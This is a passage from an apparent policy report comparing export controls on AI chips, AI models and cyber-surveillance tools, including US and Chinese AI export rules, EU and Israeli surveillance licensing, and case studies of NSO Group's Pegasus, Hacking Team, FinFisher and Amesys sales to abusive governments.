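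"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100 chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies across linked data centres, so an operator can't stay below it by spreading one customer over several sites. It also applies if the data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive. Operators that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

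The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in the rule that rented chips, like purchased ones, can train and run models that help to develop weapons of mass destruction or support cyber-espionage and disinformation. The rule exempts the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media companies run, because the bureau does not think they pose the same threat. This exemption is one of the few parts of these measures that depend on what the computing power is for. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's term for AI, adds that the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

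Private companies do much of the judging. Data centres, chip foundries and exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control from embargoed countries. A data centre operator in Johor therefore has to find out who owns or controls a start-up registered in Singapore. That may not settle whether a licence is required, because the requirement depends on where the start-up or its ultimate parent is headquartered, and a Chinese fund that controls the start-up through a minority stake may not count as its ultimate parent.

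The rule's other main control is the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the five countries the bureau rates as diversion risks. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The bureau also warns that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or by lowering their standing in the export control system. This is the closest the rule comes to judging how a state governs, but it covers only how well the state helps enforce American law.

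Singapore defended itself on broader grounds. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement that the country's position rests on "a strong rule of law" and that it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. That statement may well be true without answering a finding about diversion. Two days later, CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reported that the two governments would discuss continued "trusted access" to American technology. In Malaysia, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had by December 6 told two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the effects of the US restrictions, which could affect tens of thousands of jobs, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

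The rule may still change, as the bureau is taking public comments until January 19, 2027. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the bureau issued it without the usual advance notice and consultation, citing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Morrison Foerster expect argument over the threshold and call the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "significant but contestable". For AI models, the rule's main limit is that it applies only to chips that have gone abroad. Wiley Rein conclude that it narrows the old position on remote access without entirely overturning it, so this rule does not extend export control to a foreign customer who prompts a model on a server in Virginia.

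### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A bank in Jakarta could keep sending prompts to a Chinese model in China, but a Chinese developer would need permission to install a restricted model in the bank's data centre.

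Technology already made public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The exemption covers a lot, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and other leading Chinese labs have published the weights of many of their best-known models. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

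The draft is consistent with the fact that a provider keeps more control over a model offered through an API than over a copy of its weights. But Beijing may care at least as much about keeping its technology in China, and distinguishing between API access and weights would serve that purpose too.

### Alliance, diversion, nationality and conduct

The four measures restrict different transactions, and a foreign customer could pass under one and fail under another.

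| Measure | What mainly decides | Prompting a hosted model | Receiving weights or chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| US diffusion rule, 2025 (never enforced) | A list of countries, and company headquarters | Free | Weights: presumed denial outside 18 places. Chips: national quotas |
| US directive, June 2026 (lifted) | The user's nationality | Barred for foreign nationals | Not at issue |
| US chip rule, November 2026 | Customers' headquarters, and a country's diversion risk | Free | Chips: licence for five countries, and for data centres serving embargoed customers |
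| China's draft, October 2026 | The technology and the form of delivery | Free | Licence for restricted models deployed abroad |

If the public hospital and the interior ministry that want the same model were both in Malaysia, the diffusion rule would have presumed denial of the weights to both, and the June directive would have barred the staff of both from Fable 5. Under the November rule, a data centre that either of them owned would need a licence for advanced chips, though both could rent from an American-owned one nearby. China's draft would let both use an app but require a licence to install a restricted model for either. Had they been in Italy, the diffusion rule would have favoured both, even if the ministry planned to read journalists' messages.

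An official who reviewed an individual licence might still treat the ministry's application differently. The diffusion rule gave officials some basis for this. For example, under a simplified notification procedure for certain chips, they were to consider whether an end user's military or intelligence ties raised national security or human rights concerns. But the American measures mainly aim to keep rival states from obtaining computing power or dangerous capabilities. They give little attention to how a friendly government treats its own citizens, which European officials are supposed to consider in each surveillance export case.

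## How does cyber-surveillance licensing assess a destination?

Police in most countries may lawfully intercept telephone calls, and companies in Europe, Israel and the United States sell them the equipment. Governments can also use it against journalists and opponents, but few export controls covered it specifically until 2012. According to the Council of the European Union, the Libyan regime's use of interception tools prompted states to control exports of telecommunications interception systems that year. These include IMSI catchers, which identify and track mobile phones within radio range.

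In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement added intrusion software and network surveillance systems to its control lists. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026), a report on European surveillance exports, attributes the decision to evidence that security forces in North Africa had misused European products and to a campaign by privacy and human rights groups. Intrusion software gives its operator hidden access to a phone or computer, including the microphone and camera. Network surveillance systems search traffic passing through an internet provider.

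Both entries are narrow. Wassenaar members control the systems that generate, deliver and command intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. They control a network surveillance system only if it works on a carrier's core network, indexes the traffic by personal identifiers and maps who is in touch with whom. SIPRI calls the listed items "single-use" because their makers designed them specifically for police and intelligence agencies. It says states have left out more general tools because they feared disrupting trade in legitimate cybersecurity products. The buyer of a listed item is therefore nearly always a state agency, so an official who assesses the buyer is also assessing part of the state.

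### Licences for listed items in the EU

Wassenaar decisions do not bind the 42 participating governments, but the EU makes them binding on its members by copying them into the control list of its Dual-Use Regulation (Regulation 2021/821). Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses.

If a company in Sofia wants to sell a listed interception system to a foreign police force, it applies to the Bulgarian government, which decides whether to license the sale. The European Commission has confirmed that member states are "solely responsible" for licensing decisions, according to Human Rights Watch's *European Union Surveillance Technology Sold to Rights Violators* (2026). Governments share information about refusals and can consult one another when a company elsewhere applies to make essentially the same sale, but they can still reach different conclusions about the same police force.

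Article 15 of the Regulation requires officials to consider their country's international commitments, its foreign and security policy, the intended end use and the risk of diversion. It also refers them to the Common Position, the EU's shared rules for arms exports. Those rules require a government to refuse an arms licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer will use the equipment for internal repression. The government must also exercise "special caution and vigilance" towards countries where UN or European bodies have documented serious violations.

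Human Rights Watch objects that the Dual-Use Regulation only requires officials to consider a destination's human rights record, which would let a government note that a country jails journalists and still approve the sale. SIPRI criticizes the Common Position and its user's guide, which governments wrote with weapons in mind, for not covering how a recipient has used surveillance tools in the past. An official who follows them will ask about torture and arbitrary detention but may not ask who approves a wiretap.

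Outsiders rarely learn how officials assessed a particular destination. Poland's economic development ministry told Human Rights Watch that several agencies assess the risk of human rights violations, and that they found no such risk when a company applied to export interception systems to Rwanda. Poland licensed the sale in 2023, although Rwandan authorities had used spyware against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. The officials may have thought Rwanda's record acceptable, or they may have trusted a particular Rwandan agency in spite of it, and the ministry's answer doesn't show which.

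### Article 5 and unlisted items

Companies bring out new surveillance products faster than governments can agree on new list entries. Article 5, which the EU added to the Regulation in 2021, lets a government control an unlisted surveillance product if the product is connected with internal repression, or with serious violations of human rights or of international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and prisoners in war.

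A licence requirement can arise in two ways:

1. The national authority tells the exporter that the product is, or may be, intended for one of these uses. The exporter then needs a licence.
2. The exporter learns through its own due diligence that the product is intended for one of these uses. It must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

The authority can act on suspicion, while the exporter has to report only when it has positive knowledge. Article 5(3) also lets a member state require a licence when the exporter merely has grounds for suspicion. Governments have agreed to publish such national measures so that exporters can find them, in notices such as the European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026).

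Human Rights Watch considers it unwise to rely on exporters to report their own customers, because a company that does so may lose the sale. Germany's licensing authority is more specific than the Council about exporters who stay passive, warning that deliberately ignoring obvious signs may count as awareness.

The Council of the European Union borrows its definition of internal repression from the arms rules. The definition includes torture, summary executions, disappearances and arbitrary detention. Systematic or widespread violations normally count as serious, and an isolated one can too if its effects on the victim are severe. A published finding by the UN, the EU or the Council of Europe is a significant factor, but an exporter does not need one. This helps because a security service can change its behaviour much faster than an international body can investigate it.

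The product must also be designed mainly for covert surveillance of people, and it must work on data from information or telecommunications systems. Cameras that film a public square do not qualify on their own, but a complete system that combines them with AI or big-data analysis could. SIPRI finds the treatment of facial recognition ambiguous, because it is hard to call surveillance covert when the cameras are visible. Similarly, a general-purpose language model falls outside Article 5 on its own but might be covered as a component of a system that a contractor builds for an intelligence agency.

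By October 2024 governments and exporters had made little use of Article 5, probably in part because exporters did not understand how to apply it. Businesses had asked for worked examples of products that would need a licence, but the final guidelines contain none.

### What the 2024 guidelines ask about a country

The Council approved the guidelines on Article 5 on October 15, 2024, and the Commission published them the next day. They set out four steps for exporters:

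1. Check whether the product could be a cyber-surveillance item.
2. Assess whether a buyer could misuse it. Red flags include advertising that mentions covert surveillance, reports that someone has misused a similar product, and evidence of unlawful use against a member state or an EU citizen.
3. Examine the end user and any distributors or resellers. Red flags include an end user that belongs to armed forces with a history of repression in a conflict, or one that has exported surveillance products to countries that then used them for repression.
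4. Act on the findings. The exporter should stop activities that contribute to abuse, change its own procedures and tell the authorities what it has found.

In the third step, the Council advises exporters to learn about general human-rights conditions in the destination country. It doesn't say at that point which reports to read, how bad conditions must be before an exporter should stop, or what to find out about courts and surveillance law.

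Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Council sets a more demanding standard, under which a state may restrict rights only if the law provides for the restriction and it is necessary, proportionate and serves a legitimate purpose such as public security. An exporter could turn this into questions about a destination, such as whether a statute authorises interception and who decides whether a particular wiretap is necessary. The Council leaves exporters to work out these questions.

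The Council gives fuller advice about armed conflict, where the relevant evidence includes the recipient's record, its formal commitments, and its capacity to ensure that its forces use the equipment lawfully and do not pass it on. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose advice the Council cites, also looks at how a state trains its soldiers in the law and holds violators to account. The same sort of evidence would be valuable in assessing a police force in peacetime.

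### Human rights review in the United States

Before October 2020, American officials considered human rights mainly in applications to export "crime control" items, such as batons, polygraphs and fingerprint analysers, and focused on whether the destination country had violated human rights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Human Rights Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023) explains that reviewers now consider human rights in almost all applications for items on the US control list. They look at the item, the country, the end user, the specific end use, the risk of diversion and any safeguards offered. Exporters have to supply the relevant facts and may not "self-blind" by ignoring information that reaches them in the normal course of business.

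The country is therefore one consideration among several. The bureau can also restrict exports to particular organisations by putting them on its Entity List. It has listed Chinese government bodies and companies for their part in abuses against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. Such a listing restricts exports to the police bureau that runs a detention camp without treating every Chinese hospital as complicit.

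The most detailed official questions about a destination are in voluntary guidance that the US State Department issued on September 30, 2020 for companies that sell to foreign governments or to private buyers closely connected with them. *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes eight groups of recommendations. The table lists those that concern the state.

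| Subject | What the company should find out | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance law | What do the laws on interception and stored communications allow, and does the state follow them? | Secret, vague or missing laws; security laws that unduly restrict speech or privacy |
| Courts and oversight | Does anyone independent supervise the collection and sharing of data? | No independent judicial oversight |
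| Access to company data | Can the state make technology companies hand over data? | Access without reasonable safeguards; laws that require data to stay in the country; compulsory sharing with abusive governments |
| Networks | How far does the state control the country's IT infrastructure? | State ownership of internet or telephone providers |
| The agency's record | Has this agency targeted journalists or minorities, or misused similar products? | Reports of misuse; close ties to security services that have misused such products |
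| Present conditions | What is happening to critics and minorities, and is there a conflict? | Arbitrary detention; fighting in the region |

The State Department's recommendations treat the agency that will use the product separately from the country's laws and who controls its networks, two judgements that European officials can easily confuse. For the agency, the department recommends focusing on the specific entity within the government where appropriate. A company that follows the guidance would notice if a new cybercrime unit had a spotless record but operated in a country where no judge reviews surveillance.

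The company would then have to decide what to do about any red flags it found. The department provides no score or threshold, and a red flag doesn't by itself mean that a company should abandon the sale. This is reasonable, because many respectable states would raise at least one. Australia, for instance, requires its national electronic health records to stay in the country. But this discretion also lets a company that wants the sale find a reason to proceed.

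The department's guidance covers many more products than Article 5. It applies to products with unintended surveillance capabilities, and one factor for companies to consider is whether a buyer could use the product without modification to draw sensitive conclusions about identifiable people. A buyer could use a general-purpose AI model this way, so an American developer would have little basis for treating the guidance as irrelevant if an interior ministry asked for help with its "case files".

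The department also expects companies to limit the damage if their judgement proves wrong. It recommends contracts that let the seller withdraw the product if there is evidence of misuse and, where practicable, cloud access instead of installation on the buyer's premises. Companies should repeat their assessment before renewing a licence and after political changes in the customer's country. Many of these steps are ordinary commercial drafting. They may help even a seller that has not checked who runs the courts in the customer's country, but they do not replace that check.

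### The Code of Conduct

The United States and partner governments launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative at the Summit for Democracy in December 2021. Its participants released a voluntary Code of Conduct at the second summit in March 2023. Governments that subscribe agree to consider human rights when they review exports of goods, software and technology that a buyer could use to commit serious abuses. They also agree to consult companies, academics and civil society, and to share information about emerging risks.

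The code may help officials in a small licensing office learn what their counterparts know about a buyer. It leaves each government to make its own licensing decisions and doesn't supply a common test for assessing a country, so two subscribers could apply it in good faith and disagree about the same ministry.

### Israel's list of 37 countries

Israel first assesses the country, using a Defence Ministry list of approved destinations for cyber tools. In November 2021 the ministry cut the list from 102 countries to 37. The new list, published in Orbach (2021), *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE*, includes most of Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and India, but not Morocco, Mexico, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. According to The Record's *Israel restricts cyberweapons export list by two-thirds,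 from 102 to 37 countries*, companies can sell freely to the listed countries but need a special licence for the others. The cut therefore made sales to the removed countries harder without banning them.

The ministry told Orbach that Israel does not specify its policy on supervising defence exports. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes the 37 countries as proven democracies. The absence of Hungary and Poland gives that description some support, since they are the only EU members missing and both were in dispute with Brussels in 2021 over the independence of their courts. India's inclusion fits less well, since Human Rights Watch notes that Indian authorities have been implicated in hacking the devices of activists and journalists since at least 2019.

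Diplomacy may explain the cut as much as governance does. It came in the same month that the US Commerce Department blacklisted two Israeli spyware companies, NSO Group and Candiru. Israeli and French officials had also recently met to discuss allegations that NSO's software had been used against President Macron. Pressure from Washington and Paris gave the Israeli government good reason to produce a list that looked like a group of Western democracies.

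Israel's defence ministry says it approves cyber exports only to governmental organisations, for lawful use against crime and terrorism, and only after the buying country has committed to those terms. DW's *Israel monitoring cyber exports closer* (2021) reports that in December 2021 the ministry warned it would shut down the systems of buyers who used them for anything else. Restricting sales to governments may keep the tools away from criminal gangs, but once a country is on the list, the published conditions do little to distinguish its fraud investigators from secret police who watch the opposition.

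A country list can also grow again for reasons unrelated to governance. In November 2025 the director general of Israel's Defence Ministry approved proposals, subject to the minister's final approval, to let companies market unclassified defence products to many more countries without a licence. The ministry's *Israel MOD Advances Major Reform to Boost Defense Exports* (2025) presents this as a way to raise exports and revenue. The reform concerns defence exports in general and may not affect the cyber list.

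### What the licence figures show

In 2024, the latest year with EU figures, member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). They issued 293 authorisations and 13 denials, approving about 96% of the cases they decided. In 2023 they issued 330 authorisations and 20 denials, an approval rate of about 94%.

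Interception systems accounted for 233 of the 2024 applications, communication monitoring software for 46 and intrusion software for 18. Mulassano (2026) reports in *Dual-use goods* that there were none for forensic or investigative tools, which extract data from seized phones and computers. Their absence partly reflects how officials classify products. Human Rights Watch found trade data showing that a Swedish company, MSAB, had exported phone-extraction tools to India every year from 2023. Sweden's licensing authority replied that such devices may fall outside the EU definition if their makers did not specially design them for covert surveillance.

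An approval rate of 96% means that refusals are unusual. It doesn't necessarily mean that officials were careless, because companies may drop hopeless sales before applying, or withdraw when an official hints at a refusal. The rate also doesn't measure how much equipment went abroad, since one licence might cover a single device and another a national system. In its guidelines, the Commission asks governments for the value of the applications they refused but not of those they approved.

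Refusals also seem to be more common for surveillance items than for other dual-use goods. For those other goods, member states reported 487 denials and 18,549 individual licences in 2024, which suggests a refusal rate of 2% to 3%. The rate for surveillance items was about 4%. The comparison is rough, since some of the denials may concern other kinds of licence and there were only 13 surveillance refusals. The higher rate may mean that officials take somewhat more care with surveillance items, or that the buyers are riskier.

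Outsiders can't check how well officials judge destinations from the published figures. The Commission reports product types and destinations separately, and gives decisions only as totals for the whole EU. A reader can learn that companies applied to sell to a particular country, but not what they wanted to sell or whether officials approved it. Some governments also report incompletely. Sweden's authority withheld its 2022 applications and authorisations from the Commission on grounds of secrecy.

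The Commission defends the separation by arguing that so few companies export these products that fuller tables could identify them, and that publishing refusals by country could help competitors elsewhere in the EU take the business. The worry about identifying companies is plausible for a country with one or two exporters. Human Rights Watch answers that the Regulation calls for information on items, destinations and decisions, which can be given without naming companies. The Commission could reduce the commercial harm by publishing the combined figures after a few years, when competitors can no longer win the contracts.

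National records give a partial view of the destinations that officials approved. Bulgarian data obtained by Human Rights Watch show that various surveillance technologies were exported to 21 countries between 2020 and 2023, including Azerbaijan, Jordan, Morocco, Uganda, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The 21 include Israel, which left the other 20 off its 2021 list. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) examined one company's licences, each of which lasted a year, so Bulgarian officials had regular opportunities to reconsider. The Bulgarian economy minister says that the country does not allow exports that contradict its human rights commitments. If so, officials either judged the buyers in these countries to be exceptions or gave the countries' records little weight.

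## Why did screened surveillance tools still reach abusive users?

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, the best-known commercial spyware. Each sale needed approval from NSO, which scored the customer's country and reviewed the agency that would use the product, and then from Israel's Defence Ministry, which licensed the export. Governments still used Pegasus against journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians. NSO's position is the closest to an AI developer's, because it judged countries itself and kept some technical control over the product after delivery.

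### How NSO scored countries

NSO adopted a human rights policy in September 2019 and a formal screening procedure in April 2020, so earlier sales did not go through this screening. According to NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023), compliance staff first score the customer's country between 1 and 100. They use nine published indices covering topics such as corruption, press freedom, political stability and the rule of law, from publishers including the World Bank, Freedom House and Transparency International.

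Staff then place the proposed sale in a category from A to D, where D is the riskiest. They consider the product, where the customer may use it, what kind of agency the customer is, how long the licence would last, any sanctions, and the country's standing under human rights treaties. The score and the category together determine the risk class.

| Country score | Category A | Category B | Category C | Category D |
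|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60 | Low | Low | Moderate | No engagement |
| 46–60 | Low | Moderate | Elevated | No engagement |
| 26–45 | Moderate | Moderate | Elevated | No engagement |
| Below 25 | No engagement | No engagement | No engagement | No engagement |

NSO also keeps a list of countries where it will not do business. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021) put the number at more than 55, and two years later the company put it at 58, about three in ten UN members. NSO cited human rights, corruption and regulatory restrictions as reasons but did not name the countries, so outsiders can't check its judgement.

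In 2021 NSO raised the minimum score from 20 to 25, which is still low. The score is also an average, so the United Arab Emirates' good results on corruption and stability can offset its bad results on political freedom. NSO has not published the weights, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

NSO refused about 15% of potential new Pegasus sales on human rights grounds between May 2020 and April 2021, and about 10% of new opportunities from 2021 to 2023. Those shares probably leave out sales to excluded countries, which staff were not supposed to bring to management. The later refusals made up roughly 35% of the value of the deals that staff submitted, so the average refused deal was several times the size of the average accepted one. A company that screened only for show would have refused small deals. But NSO also wrote in 2021 that "more than half" of revenue from new opportunities came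 from low- and moderate-risk countries, so a large minority could have come from riskier ones.

### Who approved a sale, and on what terms

After the first classification, compliance staff search local and foreign media and read up on surveillance law. For riskier sales, they also hire investigators, interview the customer and obtain a local lawyer's opinion. The general counsel then sets the final risk class. A management committee of the chief executive, the head of the client business and the general counsel reviews every sale. A board committee can veto sales with elevated risk and those on which the managers disagree. NSO presents that last rule as a way to stop the commercial side from overruling the lawyers.

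In 2021 the five members of the board committee were the chief executive, the general counsel, the executive chairman, a founding partner of the fund that owned NSO and an adviser to the same fund. Decisions needed only a simple majority. By 2023 one of the five was an independent director. Most people with a vote therefore had a stake in the company's revenue. That doesn't show that they put money before human rights, and the refused deals suggest that they sometimes put human rights first.

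Israel's Defence Ministry reviewed sales next, and NSO says the ministry refused several of its applications. But the ministry also had reasons to approve sales that were unrelated to the buyer's conduct. *NSO Group had 'full access' to data collected through spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Israeli officials have long used access to Pegasus as a diplomatic tool. They were less cautious than NSO about Saudi Arabia, and pressed the company to resume a contract it had paused after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. NSO denies that its technology had any part in the murder.

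Customers also signed a contract with demanding terms. They had to:

- use Pegasus only against terrorism and serious crime, as the contract defined them;
- obtain whatever warrants local law required for each use;
- follow a written procedure under which an independent authority approves surveillance;
- avoid targeting anyone for their political opinions or for defending human rights;
- tell NSO at once about any misuse, investigate it and cooperate with NSO's own inquiry.

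NSO could suspend or end the service if a customer broke these terms. But it relied mainly on customers for information about their own breaches, and an agency that hacks an opposition leader is unlikely to report itself. NSO conceded in 2023 that there are "obvious and serious limits" to what a private company can require of a sovereign government.

### What governments did with Pegasus

Poland bought the spyware Pegasus in 2017, when the nationalist Law and Justice party was in power. Polish prosecutors allege that the government used it to surveil 578 people up to 2022. The targets included the head of the opposition's 2019 election campaign, according to Notes From Poland's *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware* (2026). Another was Roman Giertych, the lawyer of Donald Tusk, who is now prime minister. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University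 of Toronto, found that Pegasus had run on Giertych's phone at least 18 times in the last four months of 2019. A parliamentary inquiry has produced 11 criminal referrals.

Tusk is both a victim and a political rival of the accused, so his descriptions of the affair need some caution. An outside laboratory made the finding about Giertych's phone before Tusk took office. Law and Justice replies that the authorities used Pegasus only with court approval, against people they had good reason to suspect. If so, the contract's central safeguard was in place but did not protect an opposition campaign; otherwise, the agency got around the country's courts.

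NSO's scoring began too late to affect the original sale to Poland, but it would hardly have prevented that sale. Poland was an EU member that Freedom House rated as free, so it would almost certainly have scored well above the minimum. The surveillance also continued for about two years under the new procedure.

Democracies have misused other products too. Paragon, an Israeli competitor, said it sold its Graphite spyware only to the United States and other democracies. In early 2025 WhatsApp notified roughly 90 people that they had been targeted with Graphite, including an Italian newspaper editor and activists who rescue migrants at sea. Paragon ended its contracts with Italy. An Italian parliamentary committee later found that the intelligence services had lawfully monitored the activists, and found no evidence that they had hacked the editor. Nobody has publicly established who did. *Predator,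 Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) describes European victims who get few answers after years in court because governments cite national security.

A more recent Pegasus case came from Serbia. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports that Citizen Lab confirmed "with high probability" that someone had infected a student activist's phone with Pegasus between December 2025 and January 2026. The infection required no click from the owner. The activist was one of 14 people whom the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, identified as targets before local elections. Investigators could not establish who had operated Pegasus, so the case doesn't prove that Serbia was a customer, but it does show that someone with access was using the product against a campaigner almost six years after NSO began screening. NSO maintains that it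 sells Pegasus for use against crime and terrorism and stops any abuse it discovers.

### What NSO could see

NSO's most important defence is that it doesn't know how its customers use Pegasus. In 2021 the company wrote that it "has no visibility into its usage" and does not know whom its customers are investigating. Pegasus keeps a log of each operator's activity that the customer can't alter, but NSO reads the log only with the customer's permission. NSO may suspend a customer that refuses to cooperate, but it first needs a reason to ask for the log.

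NSO received 12 reports of possible misuse in 2020, and 11 of them came from external whistleblowers, journalists or campaign groups. Staff found too little information to pursue seven of the reports and fully investigated the other five. By the time NSO published its report, one of those investigations had ended with the customer losing access. From 2021 to 2023, the company received 39 reports, opened 19 investigations and cut off six customers.

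NSO also calculated that allegations of misuse over three years amounted to less than 0.5% of the times customers had used Pegasus. That percentage is a poor measure of how much misuse there was, because most people whose phones a government has hacked never find out, and those who do may not complain to NSO. The company attributes a later fall in reports to its compliance work, but reports would also fall if customers got better at hiding misuse.

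The Polish investigation has cast doubt on NSO's claim of ignorance. *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* (Smalley, 2026) describes an analysis by Poland's Internal Security Agency, which found that the server that infected phones remained under NSO's exclusive control. The Polish anti-corruption bureau that ran the surveillance lacked the passwords to many administrator accounts. Prosecutors said that data left Poland through foreign servers that NSO controlled, so the company could technically have reached it, but they acknowledged that they had no evidence that it did. Tusk's statement in December 2026 that NSO had "full access" therefore goes further than the published evidence.

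NSO says separate compartments keep its staff away from customers' data. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can run a server without reading what passes through it. NSO also had reasons not to look. Intelligence agencies would not buy a product whose maker watched them work, and a company that knew the targets' names would find it harder to deny responsibility for what happened to them.

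NSO can stop abuse by remotely shutting down a customer's whole system, which the customer can't restart. It can also limit the number of phones and the countries in which a customer may use Pegasus, and it has added a list of blocked targets. NSO could therefore act quickly once convinced of abuse, but it depended on victims and their supporters to convince it.

### Blacklisting, lawsuits and a thinner report

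In November 2021, four months after NSO published its first report, the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List. The department found that NSO had supplied spyware to governments that used it to target officials, journalists, activists and others. NSO said it was dismayed, and pointed to its compliance programme and the contracts it had ended. The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (June 2026) still described NSO as blacklisted.

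WhatsApp sued NSO over the use of WhatsApp to target about 1,400 users in 2019, and a jury awarded it $167 million in punitive damages in 2025. The judge called that excessive and cut it to about $4 million, but also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users again (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). NSO said that cutting off six customers had cost it $57 million in revenue. A seller could therefore lose less money by paying such damages than by dropping customers, though a lawsuit also brings legal fees and can lead to an injunction.

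Enforcing the injunction has proved difficult. In June 2026 Meta asked the court to hold NSO in contempt over new phishing attempts. *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the judge refused in October because WhatsApp, afraid of revealing how it detects spyware, had not given enough detail about its evidence. Victims have done worse in American courts. On September 30, 2026 a federal court in California dismissed a suit by journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation whose staff had Pegasus on their phones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* announces an appeal.

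NSO has become less open about its screening. In January 2026, while trying to enter the American market, it published a new report that omitted the number of customers it had rejected, investigated, suspended or cut off, according to Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims*. The company called this "a new phase of accountability". Nothing requires NSO to publish these figures, so outsiders lost access to them when it stopped doing so. The change followed a takeover by a Hollywood producer, who appointed a former Trump ambassador as chair. Campaign groups quoted in The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking* accused spyware makers of using an international initiative on hacking tools to whitewash their reputations.

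### Hacking Team's single licence

The Milan company Hacking Team sold spyware called Remote Control System to governments. It said it would not sell to countries blacklisted by the EU, the United States or NATO, and that an outside panel reviewed its sales. In 2014 Citizen Lab found signs of the software in 21 countries and linked it to attacks on Ethiopian journalists in the United States.

Italy could have judged each of these customers but mostly did not. In autumn 2014 the economic development ministry briefly required Hacking Team to seek permission for its exports, but it relented after the company lobbied. In 2015, when the EU's controls on intrusion software came into force, the ministry gave the company a single global licence covering dozens of countries. Officials therefore did not have to look at each buyer, and could not easily notice if a new customer in an approved country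 was a secret police force.

In July 2015, hackers published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's files. They included a contract worth about €480,000 with Sudan's intelligence service, although the company had told UN investigators that it had no current business there. The emails also showed that managers had suspended Ethiopia's service after reports of abuse and then discussed a new contract. Hacking Team insisted that it had followed the law in force at the time of each sale. That may well be true, since Italy did not control most of these sales before 2015.

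The ministry revoked the global licence in spring 2016, weeks after the Italian student Giulio Regeni was found tortured and dead near Cairo. The licence had allowed sales to Egypt. The company could still sell inside the EU and apply for individual licences to sell elsewhere. In 2019 a new owner turned it into Memento Labs, and in 2025 the security company Kaspersky traced spyware used against targets in Russia and Belarus to Memento. Memento's chief executive confirmed that the software was his company's and blamed a government customer for using an outdated version.

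### Sales that crossed borders

FinFisher, a Munich company, sold a similar product called FinSpy, which researchers found on the computers of Bahraini activists in 2012. Gamma, the British-German group that then marketed FinSpy, denied selling to Bahrain and suggested that someone had stolen a demonstration copy. In 2017 FinSpy appeared on a fake website aimed at Turkish opposition supporters, although the German government said it had issued no licence to export such software since the controls began in 2015.

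Munich prosecutors believe FinFisher sold spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without applying for an export licence. In May 2023 they charged four of its former managers over the sale, which was worth about €5 million and was allegedly routed through a company in Bulgaria to conceal it. FinFisher had filed for insolvency in 2022, after the prosecutors moved to seize its accounts. If the allegation is right, German officials could not have prevented the sale by assessing Turkey more carefully.

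Amesys, a French company, signed a contract in 2007 to supply Libya with a system for monitoring internet traffic. Journalists found the system in a Tripoli surveillance centre when the Gaddafi regime fell in 2011. The company replied that it had signed while Western governments were restoring relations with Libya, and President Sarkozy received Gaddafi in Paris in December 2007. No specific control applied to the system at the time, but even if one had, French officials who wanted better relations would have had little reason to object.

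Managers of Amesys's surveillance business later bought it and continued as Nexa in France, with a sister company in Dubai. In 2014 Nexa sold a successor system to Egypt, whose army had overthrown the elected president a year earlier. French judges charged executives of Amesys and Nexa in 2021 with complicity in torture. In late 2022 a Paris appeals court upheld the charges against Amesys over Libya and annulled those against Nexa over Egypt. Nexa's managers remained under investigation but were no longer charged. Both companies deny wrongdoing.

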